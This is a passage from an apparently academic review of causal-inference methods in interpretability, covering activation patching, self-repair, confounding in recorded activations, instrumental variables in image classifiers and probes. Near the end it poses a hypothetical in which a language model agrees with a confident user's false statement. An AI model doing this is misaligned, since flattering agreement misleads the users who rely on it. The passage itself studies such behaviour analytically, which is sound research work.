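The two directions agree when the prompts are nearly the same, as the curvature formula predicts. When the prompts differ more, the directions can give almost unrelated rankings, and for the last two tasks the agreement was worse in larger models. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the table does not show how large the disagreement is in current systems.

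Using nearly identical prompts would make the interaction small, but it would also hide some components. The indirect-object task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To do so, it has to detect that "John" occurs twice. If the altered prompt only swaps the names, one name still occurs twice, so heads that detect repetition behave much the same in both runs. Using three different names instead removes the repetition and reveals these heads. The altered prompt defines the treatment, so it limits what the indirect effect can show.

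### Heads that look important in only one direction

In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the heads again on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The outcome was the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The labels in the table give each head's layer and number.

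| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the correct name to the output | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the correct name to the output | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | Steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |

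L9H9 has the largest pure indirect effect of all 144 heads but ranks 12th by natural indirect effect. L9H6 ranks 2nd by the first measure and 142nd by the second, and its effect changes sign. It can supply the correct name when the rest of the network has processed the altered prompt, but in the intact model its contribution slightly hurts performance.

L5H5 and L8H6 show the opposite pattern because their information about repetition is useful only if other heads act on it. Writing the clean value of one of them into the altered run has almost no effect, since the rest of the network is processing a sentence without a repeated name. Removing the same head from the clean run breaks a working chain of heads. A researcher would miss most of the chain by using only denoising, and would underrate the heads at its end by using only noising.

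Interpretability researchers also test their methods on networks where the answer is known in advance. One tool, Tracr, compiles human-written programs into transformer weights. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle interactions in a trained model.

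### Effects of groups of components

Single-head effects also fail to predict what happens when a researcher overwrites many heads at once. Vaidvanathan and colleagues overwrote three groups of heads in the clean run with their values from the altered prompt:

| Heads overwritten | Fall in the score difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

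Without interaction, overwriting all the heads would do 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19 of damage. It did only 3.68, less than overwriting the circuit alone, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.5. The other 118 heads help the model name the right person when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is overwritten. Overwriting everything did less damage than overwriting the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result does not come from a few unusual prompts.

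Interactions can also make the effect of removing a group of components larger than the sum of their individual effects. In the task with years, the model completes sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. Removing the contribution of one early feed-forward layer, which processes each word separately, lowered GPT-2 small's score on this task by 0.374. Removing that of the next layer lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, or 0.216 more than the sum, because each layer could partly compensate for the loss of the other.

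The size of an interaction depends on the scale on which the outcome is measured, as in the structural mean models for counts. When Vig and colleagues patched neurons in GPT-2 small one at a time, the proportional changes in the ratio of "he" to "she" added up to 4.0. Patching all the neurons together changed the ratio by 112.3 times its original value. They concluded that the neurons act synergistically, but neurons that each multiply the ratio independently could produce a similar gap. If 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.05, their separate effects add up to 5, while their joint effect is 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130. These neurons wouldn't interact on a logarithmic scale, because their joint effect there is the sum of their separate effects.

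### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that patching can understate a component's contribution because later layers compensate for its loss. They ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, through a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each layer, they measured how much the layer's own output added to the score of the model's top answer with everything else held fixed. They also measured how much that score fell when they overwrote the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let later layers respond.

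McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, overwriting a layer lowered the score of the top answer by less than the layer's own contribution, even though overwriting may also disrupt later layers. When they overwrote an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the top answer than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score. In a patching experiment, a layer that contributed 1 point to the score would then appear to contribute only about 0.3.

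Wang and colleagues had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 and suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues saw it in a DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They suggest that training itself may sometimes damage a component, which would favour networks that can work without it, but they call this conjecture.

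In an extreme case of self-repair, an activation x normally equals the input u, and the outcome is x + f. The backup f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise. Overwriting x with 0 therefore leaves the outcome at u, so the measured effect of x is zero even though x supplied the entire outcome in the intact network.

The zero is the correct effect of overwriting x, but it is a poor measure of what x contributes when nobody intervenes. To measure that contribution, the researcher must also hold the backup at its original value, as McGrath and colleagues did when measuring each layer's direct contribution. An instrument would not solve the problem, because later layers would also respond to the changes it caused. A clinical trial would have the same difficulty if doctors noticed which patients had stopped taking their antidepressants and offered them therapy instead.

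### Interactions that single overwrites cannot detect

An experiment that overwrites only one component at a time may be unable to detect an interaction at all. Suppose head B normally copies head A, so that b = a, and both are 0 on the clean prompt. Compare two rules for the outcome:

Y = b

Y = b + 5a(b − a)

Overwriting A with 1 also changes B to 1, and both rules give Y = 1. Overwriting B with 1 leaves A at 0, and both rules again give Y = 1. Only a run that sets A to 1 while holding B at 0 distinguishes the rules, which then give Y = 0 and Y = −5.

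In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) studied this problem in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They calculated how clearly such an interaction would show up if it existed, using 185 runs, each on a pair of components. In 171 runs, the interaction's mean squared size was more than ten times as large when the experiment overwrote both components as when it overwrote one at a time.

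Kadu and colleagues then tested whether one real interaction was large. They changed a head that steers the copying heads in the indirect-object circuit and measured how much this altered the effect of overwriting a copying head. The effect changed by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, and a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. This is compatible with the large interaction of L9H9, which is with everything that bypasses that head rather than with one other head. A head can therefore interact strongly with the whole network without interacting strongly with each neighbour. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

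### Checking whether effects are the same for every prompt

Instrumental variable methods require assumptions about how effects vary because researchers can't observe a treatment's effect on each patient in a trial of, for example, antidepressants. In a language model, researchers can compute the effect of overwriting an activation for each prompt and check whether those assumptions hold.

The basic structural mean model, with effects δR + θM, requires that treatment and mediator do not interact. L9H9 violates this badly. The toy case shows what an analyst would get from such a model. Suppose the clean prompt raises m to 0.5 in one group of prompts and to 1 in another, and raises b to 1 in both. The total effects are then 1.25 and 1.5, and the two equations are

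1.25 = δ + 0.5θ

1.5 = δ + θ

Their solution is θ = 0.5 and δ = 1. This θ is the correct effect of m on the clean prompt, but the analyst would also apply it to the altered prompt, where the true effect is 2. A separately randomised instrument, of the kind Kim describes, could estimate one effect for each prompt condition.

Effects also differ from one prompt to the next. The confidence intervals that Vaidvanathan and colleagues report imply that the natural indirect effect of L9H9 has a standard deviation of about 0.6, twice its average of 0.294. The head probably helps on many prompts and hurts on many others. The standard deviation of the pure indirect effect exceeds the average in 22 of the 26 circuit heads, though several of those averages are so close to zero that even a small standard deviation would exceed them.

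Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found less extreme variation when they patched the connections between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an effect across inputs was often about half its average. When they approximated the effects from gradients, a common shortcut that avoids rerunning the model for each one, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Part of the variation in published effects may therefore come from the approximation.

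These results rule out identical effects across prompts, but Small's conditions require only that the average effects be the same at every value of the covariates, and that the level of the mediator be unrelated to its effect among similar units. Effects could vary widely across prompts and still satisfy both conditions. A researcher can group the patching results by topic or sentence template to check whether the averages differ. They can also compute the covariance between the treatment's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on the outcome.

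Each patching result is exact, but an average over prompts must still be estimated from a sample. Asiaee defines the target as an average over a stated population of prompts and interventions, and gives confidence intervals for it. If each result lies between 0 and 1, the simplest of these intervals requires about 740 runs for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence. A researcher who checks the results during the runs and stops when they look good enough needs a wider interval.

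The circuit that researchers derive from average effects can depend heavily on the sample. Méloux and colleagues drew repeated samples from the same data and used the gradient shortcut to extract a circuit from each. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Larger samples would reduce this disagreement.

### An audit of causal claims

Even an exact measurement of an overwrite's effect does not establish how the model works. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often infer how a model works from such effects without stating their assumptions. They audited ten papers on circuits, probes and two other methods for studying the inside of networks. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them, and none contained a test that could have refuted such an assumption. Five treated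 a measure of success, such as how much an overwrite changed the output, as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more did so in part.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so this small sample cannot show how common the practice is. They added an audit of 30 papers with two coders, who again recorded no dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders read only abstracts and basic details, and an abstract seldom reveals which sections a paper contains. The coders also agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging how well each disclosed its assumptions. The full-text reading is therefore better evidence, even though it covers fewer papers.

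Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt the econometric habit of stating the strategy and assumptions behind a causal claim, but they explicitly do not ask them to adopt instrumental variables. In their proposal, a paper that makes a causal claim should say so in its abstract and name its strategy. It should also list its assumptions in a numbered section, say what evidence would count against each, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

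Someone who overwrites an activation rarely needs the exclusion restriction. The assumptions that Lin and Liu list for patching are about inferring a mechanism from a measured effect. The first is that the components in a proposed circuit account for all the causal pathways, which is hard to defend when backup heads become active only after others fail. The second is that patching does not open pathways that are dormant in normal use, as it can when researchers overwrite only one direction within an activation. The third is that the outcome measure captures the behaviour in question. Wang and colleagues, for example, would have to argue that a difference between the scores of two names represents the model's ability to identify an indirect object.

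## Studies that estimate effects from recorded activations

To overwrite an activation, a researcher must be able to rerun and modify the model. An auditor may have only logs of past runs, or a file of activation summaries from a company that keeps its model private. Rerunning the model also doesn't help when the outcome lies outside it, such as whether a user who followed the model's advice would have followed a different answer. In either case, the analyst has to compare recorded runs that happened to differ in the activation.

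### Confounding by the prompt

In such a comparison, the prompt is a confounder. Suppose a neuron is more active on political prompts, political prompts contain more insults than other prompts, and insults in a prompt lead to toxic answers. The neuron will then be more active in runs with toxic answers, even if it has no effect on the answers.

Prompts vary too much to compare directly, so analysts who adjust for them usually reduce each one to a summary, such as a topic label or an embedding (a list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text). Anything the summary leaves out can still confound the comparison.

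The earlier numerical example shows what a good summary would have to contain. Its equations were M = 0.5R + RX + U + e and Y = R + 2M + 3U + noise. In a network, let U be the content of the prompt that affects both the activation M and the output, and let e be content that affects the output only through M. Suppose a summary accounts for a share a of the variance of U and a share b of the variance of e. Among runs with the same R, X and summary, the regression slope of Y on M is

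2 + 3(1 − a) / {(1 − a) + (1 − b)}

| What the summary captures | Estimated effect of M (true value 2) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about U or e | 3.5 |
| Half of U | 3 |
| 90% of U and 90% of e | 3.5 |
| All of e, nothing about U | 5 |
| All of U, nothing about e | 2 |
| All of both | No estimate |

A summary that captures 90% of both U and e is no better than no summary, because the remaining variation in M still contains U and e in equal parts. A summary that captures only e makes the bias worse, because e is the only variation in M that is unrelated to U. A more detailed summary is therefore not always safer, and an analyst who cannot observe U doesn't know which row applies.

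The stored activations may be summaries too. Many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a longer list of features, most of them zero. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. If the records contain only the smaller autoencoder's features, a missing feature could be an unmeasured confounder.

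### When the full prompt leaves nothing to compare

The last row of the table has no estimate because the full prompt determines every activation computed from it. All runs on the same prompt have the same M, so they can't be compared with a run that has a different M. This violates positivity (also called overlap), the part of sequential ignorability that requires every mediator value to have some chance of occurring in each covariate group.

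A model that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same prompt. Activations at later words also differ, because they depend on the words already sampled. But those words are part of the answer, so they affect the outcome directly as well as through the later activations.

Researchers who study the effects of texts on readers have the same difficulty. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) gives the example of a polite or rude tone. The text determines the tone, so given the whole text, the probability that it is polite is either 0 or 1. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) showed in a simulation with a single confounder that adjusting for the full text can make the estimated probabilities unstable, even when the true confounders leave plenty of overlap.

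In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) prove an upper limit on overlap. Let ε be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting from a summary of a text whether the text is treated. The share of texts whose probability of treatment lies between α and 1 − α is then at most ε/α. For example, if a classifier is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of texts have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If the "treatment" is whether a neuron is active, and the summary is the complete output of an earlier layer, the error rate can be zero.

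One remedy is to remove information about the treatment from the summary. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) subtracts from each embedding the part that the treatment predicts. In the paper's partly simulated data, this gave better estimates than adjusting for the full embedding. However, Neubrander and colleagues object to erasing all information about the treatment, because confounders also predict the treatment. In a linear regression, adding covariates uncorrelated with the treatment doesn't change the treatment's estimated effect, so complete erasure would leave the confounding in place.

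Neubrander and colleagues instead delete the words that define the treatment before computing the summary. If the treatment is a positive product review, they delete words such as "loved" and "hated" but keep those that show whether the product is a book or a film. This preserves overlap if the remaining text is related to the treatment only through the confounders. The same approach seems hard to apply to an activation, because usually no short list of words determines a neuron's value.

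### Adjusting toxic output for topic

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, tried to find out which layers of a language model are responsible for toxic answers. They used Bloomz-1B7, which has 25 feed-forward layers, and Phi-3-mini, for which they list 33. The treatment is the prompt, the mediator is the activation of one layer, and the outcome is whether GPT-4 labelled the answer toxic. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's answers and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The confounder is topic, which they defined by sorting the prompts into three clusters.

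The method estimates the outcome for a prompt r if the layer had the activation that another prompt r′ produces. It takes runs on r and gives more weight to those whose activation is typical of r′. With f for probability or density, the weight is

f(r) f(r′ | M, X) / {f(r | M, X) f(r′ | X)}

Suppose there is one topic and two equally common kinds of prompt. The activation is high in 20% of runs on the first kind and 80% of runs on the second. A run on the first kind gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 if its activation is high and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 if it is low. After weighting, the activation is high in 80% of runs on the first kind, as on the second. But if the activation is never high on the first kind and always high on the second, no weighting of the first kind's runs can make them match the second's.

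Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen because prompts determine activations. They therefore reduced each prompt's embedding from 768 numbers to 25, and each activation from 1,536 or 3,072 numbers to 25. This makes it more likely that different prompts produce similar activations. It also reduces the number of products of prompt and activation numbers in the calculation from over a million to 625. However, anything in the prompt that those 25 numbers and the topic don't capture can still confound the result.

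They chose the weights by entropy balancing, which keeps the weights as equal as possible while making the prompt numbers uncorrelated with the activation and topic. This avoids extreme weights, but it can also produce moderate weights where no comparable runs exist. This is a concern even for topic, because the topic clusters come from the prompts' embeddings. A prompt's embedding therefore largely determines its topic, and prompts from one cluster have little or no chance of occurring in another.

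After adjustment for topic, the estimated effects were more evenly spread across layers, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less localised than it seemed. One reason to doubt this is that topic hardly predicts toxicity in their data. The toxicity rates in the three topic clusters are 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini, so topic explains less than 0.2% of the variation in either model. Confounding by topic must therefore be small, and the change in the results may come from the weighting itself.

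The second is the quantity they estimate, which averages the indirect effect over all ordered pairs of prompts. Suppose a layer's activation on one prompt adds 10 percentage points to the risk of toxicity compared with its activation on another. Replacing the second activation with the first adds 10 points and the reverse subtracts 10, so the average is zero. The average can therefore detect only interactions between the layer and the prompt, and it is always zero for a layer whose effect simply adds to the rest of the network's, however large that effect is.

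Fotouhi and colleagues also argue that activation patching ignores topic, but patching compares two runs on the same prompt, so a difference in topic cannot create a false effect. The choice of prompts only determines which topics the average effect covers. Fotouhi and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and leave to future work the obvious check of switching off the layers they identified and measuring toxicity again.

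### Instruments in image classifiers

Adjusting for topic leaves every other confounder in place, which is the usual reason for using an instrument. Three early studies used instruments with image classifiers. In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020), Bahadori and Heckerman, who also worked on the toxicity study, tried to improve explanations of a classifier's answers. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) and *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) aimed to make classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes.

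| Study | Instrument | Variable in the mediator's place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahadori and Heckerman | Bird species | Visual concepts, such as a black throat | Features of the photograph |
| Tang and colleagues | Mask that blurs or hides parts of the image | The image | The classifier's prediction |
| Kim and colleagues | Change in features caused by an attack | Features of the attacked image | Features that lead to the correct label |

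The three studies use the instrument only to estimate how the variable in the mediator's position affects the outcome, and they do so mainly to train a better classifier. None of them divides the effect of a treatment into direct and indirect parts.

### Bird species as an instrument for concepts

Bahadori and Heckerman studied a type of classifier that predicts concepts from a photograph and then predicts a bird's species from those concepts. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with people's judgements on 312 concepts. A photograph's setting can mislead annotators. For example, the lighting in one picture of a pelagic cormorant led an annotator to mark the bird's back as definitely green.

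In their causal model, species affects the concepts, which in turn affect the photograph. They assume that the setting, which affects both the recorded concepts and the photograph, is unrelated to species. The first stage replaces each recorded concept with its average for the species, and the second trains a network to predict these averages from photographs. For the cormorant's green back, the annotator's score was 1, the species average was 0.12, and the network predicted 0.11.

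The method raised the share of photographs for which the correct species was among the top five guesses from 39.5% to 49.3%. The average correlation between the concepts predicted from photographs and those predicted from species rose from 0.406 to 0.508. The higher correlation is weak evidence that the method removed confounding, because the new network had learned to predict the species averages. Averaging also removes real differences between birds of the same species.

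Relevance is the easiest of the three instrument conditions to defend, since species clearly predicts many concepts. It is weaker for 112 of the 312 concepts, which the photograph predicted better than the species did. Independence is doubtful because species live in different places, so the setting of a photograph is related to the species. Gulls, for example, are often photographed near water. The exclusion restriction fails in Bahadori and Heckerman's equations, which let species affect the photograph directly as well as through the concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman deal with this by attributing as much as possible to the concepts and treating the direct path as a remainder. They chose this split rather than estimating how much of the effect goes through each path.

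In simulated data, the method came closer to the true concepts than ordinary training did, but it recovered them fully only when the confounder and the species affected separate directions of the concept vector. The causal model also describes how concepts shape a photograph. A mediation analysis of the classifier would instead estimate how the classifier's internal concepts affect its answer.

### Random masks

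Tang and colleagues took their instrument from human vision, which is sharp only near the centre of gaze. They applied masks with different centres to each image and compared the predictions. Under their assumptions, the part of the prediction that depends on the object's overall shape is proportional to the share of the image that the mask leaves visible. Misleading local patterns, such as textures and small edges, add a constant K. If a mask leaves a share s visible, the prediction is then

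Y(s) = sT + K

where T is the effect of the shape. For two masks with shares s₁ and s₂,

s₂Y(s₁) − s₁Y(s₂) = (s₂ − s₁)K

so training the classifier to make the left-hand side small should reduce K. For example, if T = 8 and K = 2, masks that show 50% and 25% of the image give predictions of 6 and 4. The left-hand side is 0.25 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5, which is −0.25 × K.

The mask satisfies all three conditions if the variable of interest is the whole masked image. It changes the image, its position does not depend on the image's content, and it can affect the prediction only through what the classifier receives. But Tang and colleagues want the effect of shape alone, and a mask also hides or reveals local patterns. They say that whether these patterns are captured or missed depends on where the mask is centred, which contradicts the assumption that K stays constant. The exclusion restriction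 therefore fails for shape, much as it did for light that stimulates several neurons at once.

The training method made classifiers more robust. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier was right on 94.4% of unaltered images and 0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The new method gave 86.9% and 43.2%, while the usual defence, training on attacked images, gave 83.9% and 43.2%. On the harder mini-ImageNet images, the usual defence did better under attack, with 13.5% right compared with 8.7% for the new method.

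Little of this improvement depends on the instrumental variable argument. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary classifier averaged 15.8% accuracy across unaltered images and four attacks. Training on masked images without the penalty raised this to 37.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 38.7%. *Causal Intervention Improves Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (2022) applied a similar idea to text, using random perturbation as the instrument for a sentence's effect on the predicted sentiment.

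### Changes in features under attack

Kim and colleagues come closest to a mediator inside the network, because they work with activations at the last convolutional layer, near the output. The instrument Z is the activation for the attacked image minus the activation for the original. The variable whose effect they want is the activation for the attacked image, T, so

T = Z + F

where F is the activation for the original image. Two networks compete in training. One looks for the part of the features that leads to the correct label, and the other looks for changes to the features that make this as hard as possible.

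Relevance holds almost by construction because Z is part of T, and the correlation between them was 0.7 to 0.9. The case for independence is much weaker. The alterations in an attack are computed to make the network misclassify a particular image, so Z depends on that image's content and label. Kim and colleagues support independence by reporting that the networks still classified 21.5% to 56.7% of attacked images correctly, but this accuracy measures robustness and does not show that Z is unrelated to the unmeasured causes of the outcome.

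To check the exclusion restriction, they passed Z alone through the rest of the network. Accuracy was 0.0% in all nine combinations of network and dataset, which they take to mean that Z has no direct connection with the outcome. But random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would be right 10% of the time. An accuracy of zero means that predictions from Z are reliably wrong, so Z carries information about the correct label. The check also doesn't test the exclusion restriction, which concerns whether Z affects the outcome when T is held fixed.

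Kim and colleagues also say they assume homogeneity, but they define it as robustness staying high for all images, not as equal effects. A more basic problem with treating this as mediation is that nothing can confound the last convolutional layer's effect on the network's answer, because the rest of the network computes the answer from that layer alone. An unmeasured cause can confound the relation between the features and the true label, but that label lies outside the network.

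Used as a training method, the approach modestly improved robustness on CIFAR-10. Adding it to five existing defences in three networks raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points. These gains do not depend on whether the instrument is valid, because a penalty can improve a classifier even when its causal justification is wrong.

### Earlier states as instruments for later ones

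A more recent proposal looks for instruments in the network's own past. Luo (2026), in *OrthoFormer*, models one hidden number in a transformer as a sequence h, with

hₜ = w hₜ₋₁ + gUₜ + noise

Uₜ = ρUₜ₋₁ + noise

Here w is the effect of one state on the next, U is an unmeasured cause that persists over time, and g is its strength. Because U affects both hₜ₋₁ and hₜ, ordinary regression gives a biased estimate of w. Luo uses an earlier state, hₜ₋ₖ, as the instrument for hₜ₋₁. This earlier state is also related to U, but its covariance with the error shrinks in proportion to ρᵏ as the lag k grows. Luo concludes that the bias shrinks at the same rate, and that any lag of two or more is better than ordinary regression.

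This argument leaves out the denominator of the Wald ratio. A longer lag also weakens the relation between the instrument and hₜ₋₁, and the bias is the first quantity divided by the second. The next table applies Luo's equations to two cases with both noise variances equal to 1. The first case has w = 0.8, ρ = 0.3 and g = 1, and the second has w = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 and g = 0.1.

| Method | U fades quickly (true effect 0.8) | U persists (true effect 0.5) |
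|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Instrument with lag 2 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Instrument with lag 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Instrument with lag 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Earlier states work well as instruments when the unmeasured confounder U fades faster than the effect of the state. If U lasts longer than that effect, using any earlier state as the instrument gives a worse estimate than ordinary regression, and the estimate moves towards ρ instead of w. In a language model, a topic or writing style that persists through the whole text could easily be a long-lasting confounder of this kind.

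Transformers also violate the exclusion restriction here, because attention lets earlier positions affect later ones without going through the position in between. Luo tested the method only on simulated sequences of the kind the equations describe, and calls testing on real data the most important next step. In the simulations, longer lags also made the instrument much weaker, with the F statistic falling about tenfold for every two extra steps.

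In *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations*, Dean, Fields and colleagues (2026) train a network to split the recorded covariates into a part that acts as an instrument and a part that acts as a confounder, rather than choosing an instrument in advance. Training can only enforce conditions that can be checked in the data, and independence and exclusion cannot be. An analyst who applied this method to recorded prompts therefore could not be sure of finding the e of the numerical example. Dean and colleagues also urge caution.

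### Comparisons with interventions

On an open model, an analyst can check an estimate made from recorded activations by overwriting those same activations. None of the instrument studies described here did this. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 compare recorded associations with interventions, but these associations are simpler than the estimates discussed above.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks neurons inside attention heads in two ways. The first uses only recorded activations. It sorts each neuron's activations into eight levels and calculates how much knowing the level reduces uncertainty about whether a prompt concerns networks. The second sets the neuron's output to zero and measures how much the log probability of the correct answer falls. The rankings can differ because a neuron's activation may indicate a prompt's subject without affecting the answer.

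*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a similar gap for features. Those that looked important from correlations were only partly causal, and the most selective features often did not have the largest effects. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) therefore uses recorded activations only to find candidate features, then tests them by strengthening or suppressing them in the running model, with random features as a comparison.

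Whether a feature has a causal role can matter even when the goal is only to predict a model's mistakes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's answers would be correct on several language tasks. On inputs unlike those used to build the predictor, features with a known causal role predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to cause.

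These comparisons show that raw associations are a poor guide to effects, but they don't show whether adjustment or an instrument would correct them. A researcher could test the toxicity estimates, for example, by copying each layer's activation from one prompt into runs on another, for many pairs of prompts, and counting the toxic answers. The researcher would have to analyze the two directions of copying in each pair separately, because additive effects cancel when the directions are averaged.

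## Could a steering vector, a prompt or random noise serve as an instrument?

A researcher can overwrite a model's activations but can't overwrite a concept in the same way, because nobody knows exactly which numbers to change to alter that concept and nothing else. Suppose a language model is less likely to correct a user's false statement when the user sounds confident. The confident wording may lead the model to represent the statement as true, or the model may still represent it as false and agree anyway. In a mediation analysis, the treatment R is the confident wording, the mediator M is how strongly the model represents the statement as false, and the outcome Y is the log odds that the model calls the statement false.

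Instruments are more useful here than for a single activation. A researcher can estimate M with a probe but cannot set it, and the rest of the prompt affects both M and the answer. The experimenters who studied anxiety about immigration had the same problem.

### Errors in probe scores

A probe typically scores a statement by how far its activation lies along one direction. *Social Priors* (2026) used such a probe to tell true statements from false ones in 15 language models. In a typical model, on 200 statements not used to build the probe, a randomly chosen true statement outscored a randomly chosen false one 96% of the time, but at a threshold that let through only 1% of the false statements, the probe recognised half of the true ones.

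Suppose the score is M plus an error that is unrelated to everything else. The score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from M. With a reliability of 0.6, a regression of Y on the score gives 60% of the true slope, so an effect of 2 appears as 1.2. Goldsmith, Chalder and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding*, describe this bias towards zero in clinical trials and correct for it with repeated measurements of each patient. Repeating the measurement does not help with a network, because the same prompt always gives the same score. The error is random only across prompts, where it varies independently of M.

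Probe error can also hide confounding. In the numerical example with unmeasured ill health, ordinary regression gave 3.5 for a true effect of 2. If the analyst had measured the mediator with a reliability of 0.6 within groups, the regression would have given 3.5 × 0.6 = 2.1. This estimate is close to the true effect only because the measurement error offsets most of the confounding bias, so a more reliable probe would move it further from the truth.

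An instrument corrects for random error in the score for M because the errors average out when its groups are compared. If the instrument raises M by 0.5, it also raises the average score by 0.5, so the Wald ratio still gives the true effect. The error does make the estimate less precise, and in the numerical example it would increase the standard error by about a quarter.

The correction fails if the instrument changes the score and the concept by different amounts. The most obvious case is steering along the probe's own direction. If p is the unit vector in that direction and h is the activation, the score is p·h. Adding αp to h raises the score by α, whatever happens to the concept. If the concept rises by half as much, the estimated effect is half the true one. A researcher can reduce this problem by reading the concept at a later layer, after the network has processed the change.

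Errors in a yes-or-no score have the opposite effect. Suppose a probe flags 50% of the statements the model represents as true and 1% of the others. If an instrument makes the model represent another 20% of statements as true, the share that the probe flags rises by only 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.098. Dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome by 0.098 instead of 0.2 roughly doubles the estimated effect of the concept. The estimated indirect effect can still be correct if the probe's error rates are the same with and without the treatment and the instrument, because the treatment's measured effect on the concept then shrinks by the same factor.

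Some probe errors are systematic. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes in early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. At layer 7, a direction that depends on negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, while a general truth direction explained about 10%. The general direction dominated by the middle layers. If an instrument negated sentences, an early probe would register a large change even if the model's representation of the facts stayed the same.

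*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a sentence is. In the same paper, presenting statements in a chat format shifted the probes' scores but still left true statements mostly above false ones. Such a shift cancels if every prompt has the same format, but if only the treated prompts have the chat format, it looks like an effect of treatment on M.

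A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that sentiment and topic cannot be separated using data in which they always change together. Similarly, a probe trained to detect falsehood might respond to any feature shared by the false statements in its training data.

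### Four candidate instruments

The researcher can assign all four candidates below at random, so independence is the easiest condition to satisfy.

| Candidate | Relevance | Exclusion restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Random edit to the prompt | Often strong | Fails if the model uses the new words directly |
| Steering vector with random strength | Strong for many concepts | Fails if the vector changes anything else that affects the answer |
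| Random noise in activations | Very weak in any one direction | Holds on average if the other effects are unrelated to the effect on the concept |
| Random word choice in written reasoning | Strong if the model is undecided | Fails for most summaries of the text |

Homogeneity is less of a problem than in a trial because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a push and calculate a separate Wald ratio for each prompt. The effects can then differ between prompts. Within each prompt, a unit of change in the concept must still have the same effect whether the instrument or the treatment causes it, and whether the total change is small or large.

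### Edits to the prompt

A researcher could add a sentence such as "An encyclopaedia says this is false" to a random half of the prompts. The sentence would probably change M, but its words would stay in the prompt, where every later layer can use them. The model might answer "false" by copying the word, even if its representation of the statement had not changed.

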